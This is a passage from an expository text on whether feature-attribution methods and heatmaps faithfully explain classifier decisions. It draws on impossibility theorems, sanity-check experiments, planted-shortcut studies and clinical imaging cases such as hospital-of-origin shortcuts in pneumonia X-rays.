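A perfect rule scores 1 on both. Someone who ignores the attribution and rejects with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ. The theorem states that for every complete and linear method, and every rule,

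specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no way of reading the scores has a better guarantee than a biased coin.

Bilodeau and colleagues need two assumptions. The first is that the feature can take values further than δ from its present value and that the baseline puts some weight on such values. A black image normally does, and so does a set of training examples if at least one lies far enough away. The second is that the class of models includes models that behave in either of the two ways near the input and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this condition because they can represent any piecewise linear function.

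The proof uses models that depend only on feature j. Linearity reduces the attribution to a problem with one feature, and completeness then makes the score equal to the model's output at the input minus its average output over the baseline. The hypotheses restrict the model's behaviour only near the input, so its outputs further away can be chosen to give the average, and therefore the score, any value. The proof chooses them so that one model satisfying the null hypothesis and another satisfying the alternative receive the same attribution. If a rule rejects the null hypothesis with probability h when given that attribution, its specificity is at most 1 − h and its sensitivity at most h, so the two add up to at most 1.

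The result also holds for groups of features, so it applies to patches of an X-ray as well as to single pixels. A network's output can depend heavily on a hospital's mark even when the score over the mark is near zero. A regulator who clears a network because of that score needs a further reason to trust the score.

The theorem concerns guarantees, and a rule without a guarantee may still be right most of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculated an average over a very simple family of models, a·xⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution and the input is 1. For suitable baselines, every complete and linear method gives a score with the wrong sign (opposite to the slope at the input) in a quarter to a half of cases.

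### Eight datasets

Training might still produce networks on which attributions work better than the theorem guarantees. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues used five tables of data (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in a bacterium and the age of shellfish) and three sets of small images (handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects). For each dataset they trained ten networks and drew 20 test examples. They then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the outputs. From these they could correctly answer whether raising the feature increases the output more than lowering it does, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature.

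SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but were also close to guessing on the images. Integrated Gradients generally worked better with a baseline that set every feature to its minimum than with a baseline of zeros, though a user could not have known this in advance.

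These results make it less likely that ordinary training removes the problem, but they are limited evidence about a hospital's network. In the image experiments, each feature was a single pixel, whereas a radiologist looks at patches. SHAP was also only approximated for images, by blocking out groups of pixels. The tabular data are closer to the records that lenders, courts and intensive-care units use, and the choice of method made a real difference there.

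One response is to abandon the axioms. *Prospector Heads* (2024) cites the theorem as a reason for designing an attribution method whose scores need not add up to the output. The theorem does not apply to this method, but that does not prove that the scores are reliable.

### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then putting it to the model. To find out whether the output depends on a feature near a given input, an auditor picks n values of the feature at random within δ of the present one, runs the model on each, and concludes that it does if any output differs by more than ε. This test never raises a false alarm. Its sensitivity is

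1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With L = 1, a feature that may move by 5% and an output change of 1%, each query has a 40% chance of exposing the dependence, and five queries give a sensitivity of 0.92. For ten features that may vary together, the researchers put the cost at roughly 20,000 queries for a sensitivity above 90%. The number grows exponentially with the number of features, so random sampling is hopeless for a mark that covers several hundred pixels.

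An auditor can avoid much of that computation by testing only the changes that matter. To learn whether a pneumonia network relies on the hospital's mark, the auditor can submit the same films with the mark painted out or replaced with another hospital's, which takes one or two extra runs per film.

Direct queries also have weaknesses. The formula requires a value for L, which a vendor may not know. The altered inputs must look like real ones, and the answer covers only the changes someone tried. An auditor who removed one finding at a time would miss how the alarm in the earlier example works, because either of its two findings was enough to trigger it. Patients and defendants can rarely run such tests, because they have no access to the model.

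### Recourse and robustness

A person affected by a decision often wants recourse, here meaning a change they can make that would alter the decision. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, call an attribution recourse-sensitive if it always points from the person's current data towards some reachable input that gives them the outcome they want. They call it robust if it is continuous, so that a tiny change in the input never makes the scores jump. Robustness matters for equal treatment because two nearly identical applicants would expect similar advice.

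Fokkema and colleagues prove that no single method can have both properties for every model. Their simplest example is f(x) = x². Suppose a person wants to raise the output by 1 and can move x by at most 2 in either direction. If x is below −0.75, only a move to the left achieves this. If x is above 0.75, only a move to the right does, and in between either will work. The attribution must therefore be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75. If it is continuous, it must pass through zero somewhere in between, where it gives the person no direction even though either direction would work.

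SmoothGrad fails in this way because its score for this function is 2x, which is zero at x = 0. Counterfactual explanations provide recourse because they always identify a change that works, but they are not robust because that change can switch from one option to another between neighbouring inputs.

The researchers also tried a program that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected picture, the gradient methods, LIME and SHAP all gave flat maps, although darkening the background would have been enough to get it accepted.

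This result is less damaging in practice than it appears. The conflict arises where the best advice switches from one option to another, and it would be resolved by listing all the workable options, as Fokkema and colleagues suggest. They put recourse before robustness when a method cannot provide both. They also show that the conflict disappears for a yes-or-no decision if the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that every point on a straight line between two accepted inputs is also accepted. This condition holds for linear classifiers but not for most networks.

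Scores can also change when a developer retrains the model on the same data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can follow each model faithfully, stay the same across retraining and put every pair of features in order. For example, a lender's model might use income and debt-to-income ratio as inputs. One training run may produce a model that relies more on income, and the next an equally accurate model that relies more on the ratio. A ranking that follows each model will change between runs, while a fixed ranking will be wrong about one of the models. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

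They conclude that audits based on SHAP are unreliable in such cases. That conclusion is too strong for a regulator examining one finished model, because the ranking may be correct for the model that people will actually use. But if the vendor retrains the model after approval, the ranking may change only because the random starting point did. Averaging the scores over at least 25 models makes the ranking stable, but interchangeable features are then reported as ties.

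### Features that only remove noise

Even a score that correctly describes the model can mislead people about the world. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, base this argument on what statisticians call a suppressor variable. Suppose that

x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

and that the task is to predict the signal. The best predictor is x₁ − x₂, which removes the noise completely. It gives x₂ as much weight as x₁, with the opposite sign, although x₂ on its own predicts no better than chance.

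Haufe and colleagues give a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model adjusts the reading for the patient's age. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk score is the pressure minus half the age. A 70-year-old with a pressure of 145 and a 30-year-old with 125 both score 110. If the younger person is the baseline, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give the older patient +20 for pressure and −20 for age. A doctor could easily conclude that the model treats old age as protective, when it is only using age to correct the pressure reading.

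The uninformative feature can even dominate. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the case where the noise in the two features is only partly correlated. The best linear model then has weights in the ratio

w₂/w₁ = −c × s₁/s₂

where c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the amounts of noise. If c is 0.8 and x₁ is three times as noisy as x₂, the feature without information has 2.4 times the weight of the one that carries the signal. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and both the interventional and the conditional versions of SHAP all give x₂ a nonzero score. Erasing x₂ also makes the predictions worse, so an erasure test would confirm that it matters. The methods that gave x₂ a score of exactly zero all use the statistics of the training data as well as the model.

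Whether a nonzero score for x₂ is a mistake depends on the question being asked. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that some applications need scores that are true to the model and others need scores that are true to the data. Changing x₂ alone changes the output, so a nonzero score is true to the model. Haufe and colleagues judge scores by the data, counting a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with what is being predicted. Their argument therefore weakens the claim that an important feature must be relevant to the disease or the crime more than it weakens the claim that scores show what a model used.

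This creates a problem for audits of discrimination. Suppose police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, so that its residents collect more arrests for the same conduct. A model that forecasts reoffending could give the neighbourhood a large weight because it penalises the residents, or because it corrects their arrest counts for the extra patrols. An auditor cannot tell which from the size of the score, and even its sign is hard to interpret without knowing how the arrest data arose. Replacing the network with an interpretable linear model does not help, because its weights are ambiguous in the same way.

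The proofs of Wilming and colleagues cover a linear model with two features, one of which is a suppressor that has no association with the target. Real features are seldom entirely unassociated with the target. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found in *Feature salience* that visual prominence explains high attribution scores in photographs much better than suppression does.

### What the theorems leave standing

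For a linear model, Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP both reduce to a feature's weight times its difference from the baseline value. Anyone who knows that the model is linear can recover the weights from the attributions and predict the model's output for any input. That is enough to know how the model behaves, but not whether a feature is a suppressor.

For small enough changes to the input, the gradient can also distinguish a flat output from a changing one with perfect specificity and sensitivity, as Bilodeau and colleagues prove. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have no such guarantee. But the gradient doesn't show how small the changes must be, and they might have to be far smaller than any that a patient's body or an applicant's finances could undergo.

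Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, examine what a reader must already know about a model for an explanation to add anything. They start with all the models the reader considers possible and keep those that give the observed output. They call an explanation uninformative if it does not narrow down the predictions that the remaining models could make on other data. Their results cover tabular data and depend on how complex the possible models are.

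| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even one with a limited slope | A function whose slope is limited and changes at a limited rate |
| Interventional SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A decision tree of limited depth |
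| Counterfactual that is certainly the closest | None of these | Any of these |

The guarantee for the closest counterfactual has little practical value at present, because the usual programs search for a nearby case without guaranteeing that it is the nearest. Günther and colleagues prove that if one explanation is uninformative in this sense, any finite number of them is too, so a regulator who does not know how complex a model is cannot make up for that by asking the vendor for more heatmaps.

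All of these negative results are about whole classes of models, including models that no training program would ever produce. A network trained on 100,000 chest films may be much smoother than the functions in the proofs, and its attributions may therefore be more useful. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theorem does not rule this out. Günther and colleagues define information as what a reader can rule out with certainty, and leave open whether many explanations could make some models improbable. They regard explanations as a useful heuristic for exploring data and finding bugs, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm.

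In a hospital or a court, a developer who relies on a network's smoothness ought to demonstrate it. Günther and colleagues show that a gradient becomes informative if it is known to be stable around the input, so the developer could report how much the gradient varies among cases close to the patient's. An auditor could also change the highest-scoring features by realistic amounts in a sample of cases and count how often the output moves in the direction implied by the scores.

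## Tests on networks whose grounds are known

An auditor usually can't check whether a heatmap is right, because nobody knows which features the network used. Researchers therefore set up tests whose correct result they know in advance. Some randomize a network's learned weights, which should change a faithful heatmap. Others add a feature to the training data that reveals the label, then check whether the attribution highlights it.

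A planted feature can test an attribution method only if the network relies on it. Researchers check this by adding the feature to new inputs and seeing whether the output changes. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) plants shortcuts in images paired with text and applies a stricter rule, keeping only the inputs on which the network followed the shortcut despite contrary evidence. For text alone, Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol that plants particular words, confirms that the model uses them, and checks whether the attribution method ranks them near the top.

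### Scrambled networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps hardly did, even when every weight was random. This variant of the gradient method discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives crisp, attractive outlines. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that finds outlines in a picture without using a network.

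With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had lost their trained weights, but the signs of the scores became random almost at once. The outline survives whatever the network does, because the scores are calculated partly from the pixel values.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks did no better than guessing on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and Integrated Gradients still showed its shape. If a heatmap stays the same when a network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

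Later work weakened the case for using the test to rank methods. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the choice of task can determine the result. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a correct map highlights it, but a map from an untrained network may do so too. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the correct map had to look different from an untrained network's. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as one of an espresso and one of a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both halves for an untrained one, so guided backpropagation passed the test.

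Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, add that the test gives noisy maps good scores. The usual similarity measure depends on how much two maps vary together, and two maps of random dots barely do, so they get a near-perfect result. Scrambling the later layers also leaves the earlier ones intact. If the early layers filter out a patch of grass, the later layers can't respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after scrambling.

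Binder and colleagues also compared the scrambling test with one that covers parts of the image and records the change in output. On the covering test, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, although guided backpropagation does worse than both on the scrambling test. Passing the scrambling test is weak evidence that a map is faithful, but the test can still expose a method that ignores the network, provided the tester knows that the correct map should change.

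### Shortcuts the user does not know about

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a finished network for knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag. To recreate this situation, they used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs, and gave one class of images a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, which were used to judge bone age, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

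They counted a network as relying on a signal if adding it to images of other classes changed the network's prediction to the marked class for more than 85% of them. A normal network had to stay below 10% for all three signals. They then compared heatmaps by structural similarity, which is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. The table gives the averages for the tag in the hand X-rays.

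| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged image, network that relies on the tag, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tagged image, normal network, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Untagged image, network that relies on the tag, against the normal network | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

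The first row shows that the methods can find a visible tag, and the second shows that they also highlight the tag when the network ignores it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient's map resembled the tag slightly more for the normal network (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71). An engineer could not conclude from a highlighted tag that the network used it.

The third row represents the engineer who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods would not alert her. On their own scale, anything below 0.4 is weak similarity, so three of the four methods did give different maps for the two networks. But she has only one network and no normal version to compare it with, and a heatmap cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the image. With the blurred background, no method worked reliably even when the signal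 was known.

The study also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. Without explanations, the median rating for the defective classifier was 4. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned people about possible shortcuts. The maps made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the classifier. Only one group rejected it, with a median of 2. The researchers had warned that group and given it a different kind of explanation, which measures how much the output depends on a concept the user names, such as "tag".

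*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may be effective against unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) uses a statistical test instead of inspecting single images. The test divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by their attribution scores, and compares the rankings of three models over a whole dataset. A regulator could require a vendor to train the comparison models, but a doctor with one patient's heatmap has no comparable test.

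### Visible features and useful features

In a well-known case, layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and the network turned out to be using the watermark as a shortcut. In 2026, Clark and colleagues tested whether such attribution maps show what a network has learned or merely what stands out in the picture. They made three training sets from 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another it appeared on half of each, and in the third on none.

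The networks trained on the first set learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar images and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. The networks trained on balanced watermarks scored 0.89 on both kinds of test set.

The heatmaps showed almost none of this difference. Across five methods, including Integrated Gradients and two versions of LRP, pixels under a watermark had about twice the average score, whichever training set the network had learned from. In a statistical model of these scores, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45–67% of the variation. Whether the watermark had been a shortcut or balanced during training explained only 2–3%.

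The researchers found further evidence by reversing the colour code, storing the same pictures with high numbers for dark pixels and low numbers for bright ones. The networks were just as accurate, but some methods now gave the watermark a lower score than the same area without it. A second experiment, which changed the lightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles, gave similar evidence for every method but one.

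These results do not prove that the maps were unfaithful. The AUC of the networks that had never seen a watermark fell from 0.90 to 0.85 when it appeared mostly on dogs, so the watermark affected their outputs and should have received some score. A network trained on balanced watermarks may also have used the watermark's pixels as a suppressor, to cancel out its effect. The study used one type of network with default settings, and it discarded the signs of the scores. In the scrambling test, those signs had carried the useful information about Integrated Gradients.

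The watermark indicated "dog" in the first network and carried no information about the class in the second, yet the two networks' maps looked nearly the same. A bright patch over a hospital's mark is therefore a reason to test the network with the mark removed, but it does not establish that the network learned a shortcut.

### Shortcuts missing from the image

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, describe a case where an ordinary heatmap could not have explained the network's mistake. They put a red square in the corner of every training picture of a sheep, but not in the pictures of cows. The network learned to rely on the square, and then often classified sheep without one as cows. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, although the missing square had caused the mistake.

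Their remedy traces the decision back to the training images in three steps:

1. For the test image and each training image, compute how the network's weights would have to change to reduce its error on that image.
2. Measure how closely the two changes point in the same direction. A strong match means that learning from the training image helps with the test image, and a strong opposition means that it does harm.
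3. Compute the gradient of this match with respect to the pixels of the training image, and draw it as a heatmap over that image.

For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the maps highlighted the square. In another experiment, the researchers raised the share of training pictures of dogs that had a patch from 0% to 100% in 17 steps. As the patch became more common, networks increasingly mistook ships with the patch for dogs, and a growing share of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside it.

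Such graded designs help to separate a network's use of the patch from the patch's visibility, because the patch looks the same at every step. *Hide and Seek* (2026) also uses one, to test whether the scores for real content fall as a classifier comes to depend on a coloured block. Bacha and George's experiment separates the two only partly, because when few training images have the patch, few of the images chosen for the maps are likely to have it, and the rest have no patch to score.

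The method also requires the training images and the network's weights. A vendor has both and a regulator might demand them, but a hospital seldom has either and a patient never does. Ordinary attribution might have found the square in a picture that contained it, so anyone who suspects a particular shortcut should start with inputs that show it.

### Why deletion scores are disputed

For a real network with no planted answer, researchers usually measure faithfulness by removing or restoring parts of the input. The deletion score removes the highest-scoring pixels first and records how quickly the output falls. The insertion score starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, treat these scores as a common standard and train a second network to produce maps that do well on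 them.

Software that removes part of an image has to fill the gap with something, such as black, grey or noise, and the network may never have trained on such a picture. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives an example from a brain scan. The classifier correctly detected a tumour, but when the researchers blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, it classified the brain as healthy, even though the tumour was still visible.

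This distortion, called missingness bias, affects the explanations as well as the scores. LIME and SHAP also work by blanking parts of the input, so they could mistake the blacked-out background for evidence of a tumour. Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class on intact inputs and on partly blanked ones. In the brain scans, the errors consistently leaned towards "healthy".

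Their correction leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its outputs with a linear formula, fitted so that the output for a blanked copy of an input matches the output for the original input. For a model with two classes, the formula has only six numbers. On eight medical datasets, which included X-rays, exam questions and patient records, it often reduced the bias more than retraining the whole network, although retraining did better on the brain scans. LIME and SHAP also ranked features better on the corrected brain-scan model. Those rankings describe the corrected model, so a hospital that keeps using the original would be reading explanations of a slightly different model.

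The choice of filler can also change which attribution method scores best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 methods on one image network and found that their ranking on the deletion test changed with the filler. They prove that this happens even for a linear model, whose workings are fully known. Suppose feature A has weight 3 and value 1, and feature B has weight 1 and value 5. Setting A to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting B to zero lowers it by 5, so B should rank first. Adding the same amount of noise to each feature instead changes the output three times as much for A, so A should rank first.

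The ranking by insertion was steadier because about 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside anything the network had trained on. A method can score well on such images by making them look normal as fast as possible, whether or not it finds the grounds for the network's decision.

Some tests also favour methods that resemble them. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that a method which scores words by zeroing them should in theory be unbeatable on deletion and insertion tests that measure the change in probability. Møller and colleagues' trained maps have a similar advantage, though they also did well on other measures. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that a high insertion score shows only that the restored pixels are enough to produce the output in that series of altered images. The network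 may reach that output by a different internal route.

A poor score is also hard to interpret. In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025), SHAP's average insertion score was worse than that of a random ranking. The test replaced missing features with random numbers, so SHAP may have ranked the features badly, or the test may have used inputs that SHAP was never meant to describe. Deletion scores are most useful when the replacement values are realistic for the setting and several choices of values give the same ranking. Even then, a method can score well by highlighting a suppressor.

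### When methods disagree

Suppose a doctor runs two methods on the same X-ray, and one highlights the lung while the other highlights the collarbone. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) describes how researchers measure such conflicts. They check whether the methods pick the same features, rank them in the same order, and agree on which ones raise or lower the output. Even a single method can give conflicting results, since changing the size of the grey square in occlusion can change which part of the image the map highlights.

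Two maps can disagree without either being wrong. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between methods of the same general kind to differences in how they fill in absent features and how they treat features that act together. In the earlier alarm example, occlusion and Shapley values gave different scores, and both were correct because they measured different things.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines models that make the same predictions but receive different attributions, and links the difference to the type of model. It also cites a finding that practitioners cannot reliably resolve conflicts between methods. A doctor seeing patients is unlikely to do better. The developer should decide beforehand which question the heatmap is meant to answer, choose the method accordingly, and report how much the result changes with the settings. Otherwise a vendor can try several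 methods and show the most reassuring heatmap.

Agreement between methods doesn't prove that they are right either. The five methods in Clark and colleagues' study all highlighted the watermark, whether or not it had helped the network to recognise dogs. Methods that share a weakness will agree for the wrong reason, so averaging their maps would not have corrected the error.

A developer acting in bad faith can also make a biased model's explanations look unbiased. Galinkin discusses this practice under the name "fairwashing".

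### From planted cases to real systems

Planted shortcuts are simpler than most real ones. Researchers choose a tag, a square or a watermark because they can control it and know where it is. A real network might rely on the noise of a particular scanner, which covers the whole image, or on a chest drain, which lies beside the disease. The blurred background is the nearest equivalent in these experiments, and the methods did worst on it. Clark and colleagues warn that artificial lesions can also make a method look better than it is, because they stand out more than real ones.

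Even when researchers plant a cue for the network to use, they partly assume what the correct map is. Adebayo and colleagues compared their maps with an ideal map that gave all the credit to the tag. Their check shows that adding the tag is usually enough to change the predicted class, but not that the network ignores the bones. A score of 0.65 may therefore reflect a faulty heatmap or a network that used both the tag and the bones. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), which tests maps on simple shapes drawn over crowded scenes, explains that the correct map is even harder to establish for real photographs. Outlining a bird, for example, isn't enough, because the network may also have used the background.

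The experiments also cannot show how common shortcuts are in the networks that hospitals and police forces buy, which affects how far a warning can be trusted. Suppose, with invented figures, that a heatmap gives a warning for 80% of networks with a shortcut and 40% of those without. Two in three warnings would be correct if half of all networks had a shortcut, but fewer than one in five would be correct if only one network in ten had one.

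## Studies of what clinical models rely on

Researchers studying a working clinical network have no known correct answer to check a heatmap against. In the best-known cases, they combined attributions with other evidence, such as films from another hospital, altered images, or a second network trained to predict the suspected shortcut. How much the heatmaps contributed varied by case.

### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

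Zech and colleagues trained networks with CheXNet's design on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. A network trained on X-rays from both reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana.

Differences in disease rates explain much of the gap. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films and 1.2% of the NIH films, so in the pooled data about nine in ten films with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and four in five films without it came from NIH. A program that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film had an AUC of 0.861. The trained network's AUC was much lower within a single system than on the pooled data, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

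The drop in Indiana could have had causes other than a shortcut, since the three systems labelled their films differently and only 39 of the 3,807 Indiana films showed pneumonia. So the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two training systems. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and varied only the split, from 5% in both systems to 9.9% in one and 0.1% in the other. A network trained with equal rates did about as well in Indiana as on new films from its own two systems. With a roughly tenfold difference in either direction, the network did better than the balanced one on films from its own systems and worse on those from Indiana. This is strong evidence that the network had learned to use the hospital as a clue.

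Zech and colleagues made the heatmaps in this study for a separate network, which they had trained to identify the hospital system a film came from. So many parts of an NIH film counted as evidence for NIH that individual marks, such as the letter labeling the side of the body, stood out only after the researchers subtracted the average score. The maps show which features can identify a hospital system, but they do not show that the pneumonia network used them.

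Later accounts blur this distinction. Delzer and Bender (2026) write in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that the pneumonia model based its predictions on hospital-specific markers instead of the disease in the lungs. The experiment with disease rates supports the more general conclusion that the network used some sign of the hospital, and the heatmaps suggest that such signs were all over the film.

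### COVID-19 and the source of the data

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examined networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays but failed in new hospitals. Developers had often taken the positive films from one collection and the negative films from another, so any difference between the collections could serve as a shortcut. Explanation methods, including attribution, indicated that the networks relied on such differences, for example the side markers on the films, instead of signs of disease.

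*Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* reports that the researchers also used generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images. Such a network can redraw a COVID-positive X-ray to resemble a negative one. If it changes a marker or the edge of the image, the two groups of X-rays differ there. This is evidence about the data, and a separate test is needed to show whether the diagnostic network uses the difference.

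DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing at another hospital is not enough either, because the second hospital's films may contain the same shortcut. If both hospitals X-rayed their sickest patients in bed and the others standing up, a network that recognised the patient's position would pass the external test without detecting the disease. A heatmap might give reason to suspect this even though the accuracy figures would not.

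A developer can also look for shortcuts before training a diagnostic network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast. If one can separate the positive films from the negative ones, a diagnostic network could use that property as a shortcut. The method found differences in both sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection that computer scientists assembled, but found neither in three collections that medical professionals curated. Sharpness and contrast belong to the whole image, so a heatmap would have had no particular place to highlight.

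A systematic review a year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable imaging models for COVID-19. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason and says that more data does not necessarily help. More films from the same two mismatched sources would only make the shortcut easier to learn.

### Ink on the skin

Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before they remove it. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested whether the ink affected a melanoma classifier approved for use in Europe. They compared its outputs for 130 lesions with and without markings. The classifier correctly identified 84.1% of the harmless moles as benign without ink, but only 45.8% with it. When the researchers cropped the pictures to remove the ink, the figure rose to 97.2%.

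Each comparison used the same mole, so the ink must have caused the fall from 84.1% to 45.8%. A heatmap might have drawn attention to the ink, but it could not have established this effect as firmly. The result after cropping was better than the result for unmarked skin, so something else around the moles may also have been misleading the classifier.

### Heatmaps and radiologists' outlines

Another approach is to ask radiologists to outline the disease and then measure how well a heatmap matches the outline. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues did this for ten findings and seven attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. They divided the area shared by the map and the outline by the total area the two cover, and they also checked whether the map's highest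 point lay inside the outline. Other radiologists outlined the same films so that the maps could be compared with human performance.

All seven methods matched the reference outlines significantly less well than the radiologists did. Grad-CAM was generally the best of them. It fell furthest short of the radiologists on findings that were small or had complex shapes, and its maps matched the outlines better when the network was more confident. Part of the gap comes from Grad-CAM's coarse grid, which cannot trace a small nodule even if the network relies on nothing else.

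*Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2021) tested eight heatmap methods on images of collapsed lungs and pneumonia. Its measure of overlap runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a heatmap covers more of the disease and less of the healthy tissue. The table compares the heatmaps with networks trained on experts' annotations to locate the disease.

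| Finding | Eight heatmap methods | Network trained to locate the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 0.024 to 0.224 | 0.404 |
| Pneumonia | 0.160 to 0.519 | 0.596 |

The comparison is uneven because the networks behind the heatmaps had received only a label for each film and no locations. Still, a hospital that wants to know where the disease is should use a network trained to find it rather than rely on a heatmap. The researchers also scrambled the networks' weights to test whether the heatmaps depended on what the networks had learned. Five of the eight methods failed this test on collapsed lungs, and two failed it on pneumonia.

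When a heatmap and an outline disagree, there are several possible reasons:

- The network relied on a shortcut, such as a chest drain, and the map shows this correctly.
- The network relied on the disease, but the map is unfaithful.
- The network relied on a genuine sign outside the outline. A collapsed lung, for example, can push the heart and windpipe to one side.
- The outline is wrong or incomplete.

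A low overlap score can come from a fault in the model or a fault in the heatmap. An auditor can try to tell which by replacing the outlined area with realistic healthy tissue. If the output barely changes, the model did not need the disease to reach its answer. If the output falls sharply even though the heatmap had highlighted another area, the heatmap missed something that affected the output.

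Agreement between heatmaps and radiologists is not reassuring by itself either. *Impact of Lung Segmentation* describes a study by Bassi and Attux, who used one network to isolate the lungs and another to classify the X-ray. Their heatmaps highlighted areas that radiologists also considered important for COVID-19, but the experiments pointed to a bias in the database.

### Signals with no single location

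Overlap scores are based on the assumption that the evidence for a decision is in a particular part of the image. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found a case where it may not be. They trained networks to predict patients' recorded race, which human experts cannot see in these images. On X-rays the networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99, including on data from other hospitals.

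The researchers then tested some obvious explanations. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the distribution of diseases and breast density each reached 0.61. The networks could still recognise race when the researchers restricted the images to particular regions of the body or filtered out fine or coarse detail. Heatmaps did not reveal how the networks recognised race. If the signal is present almost everywhere, a map can highlight most of the film without showing a doctor what the network has detected.

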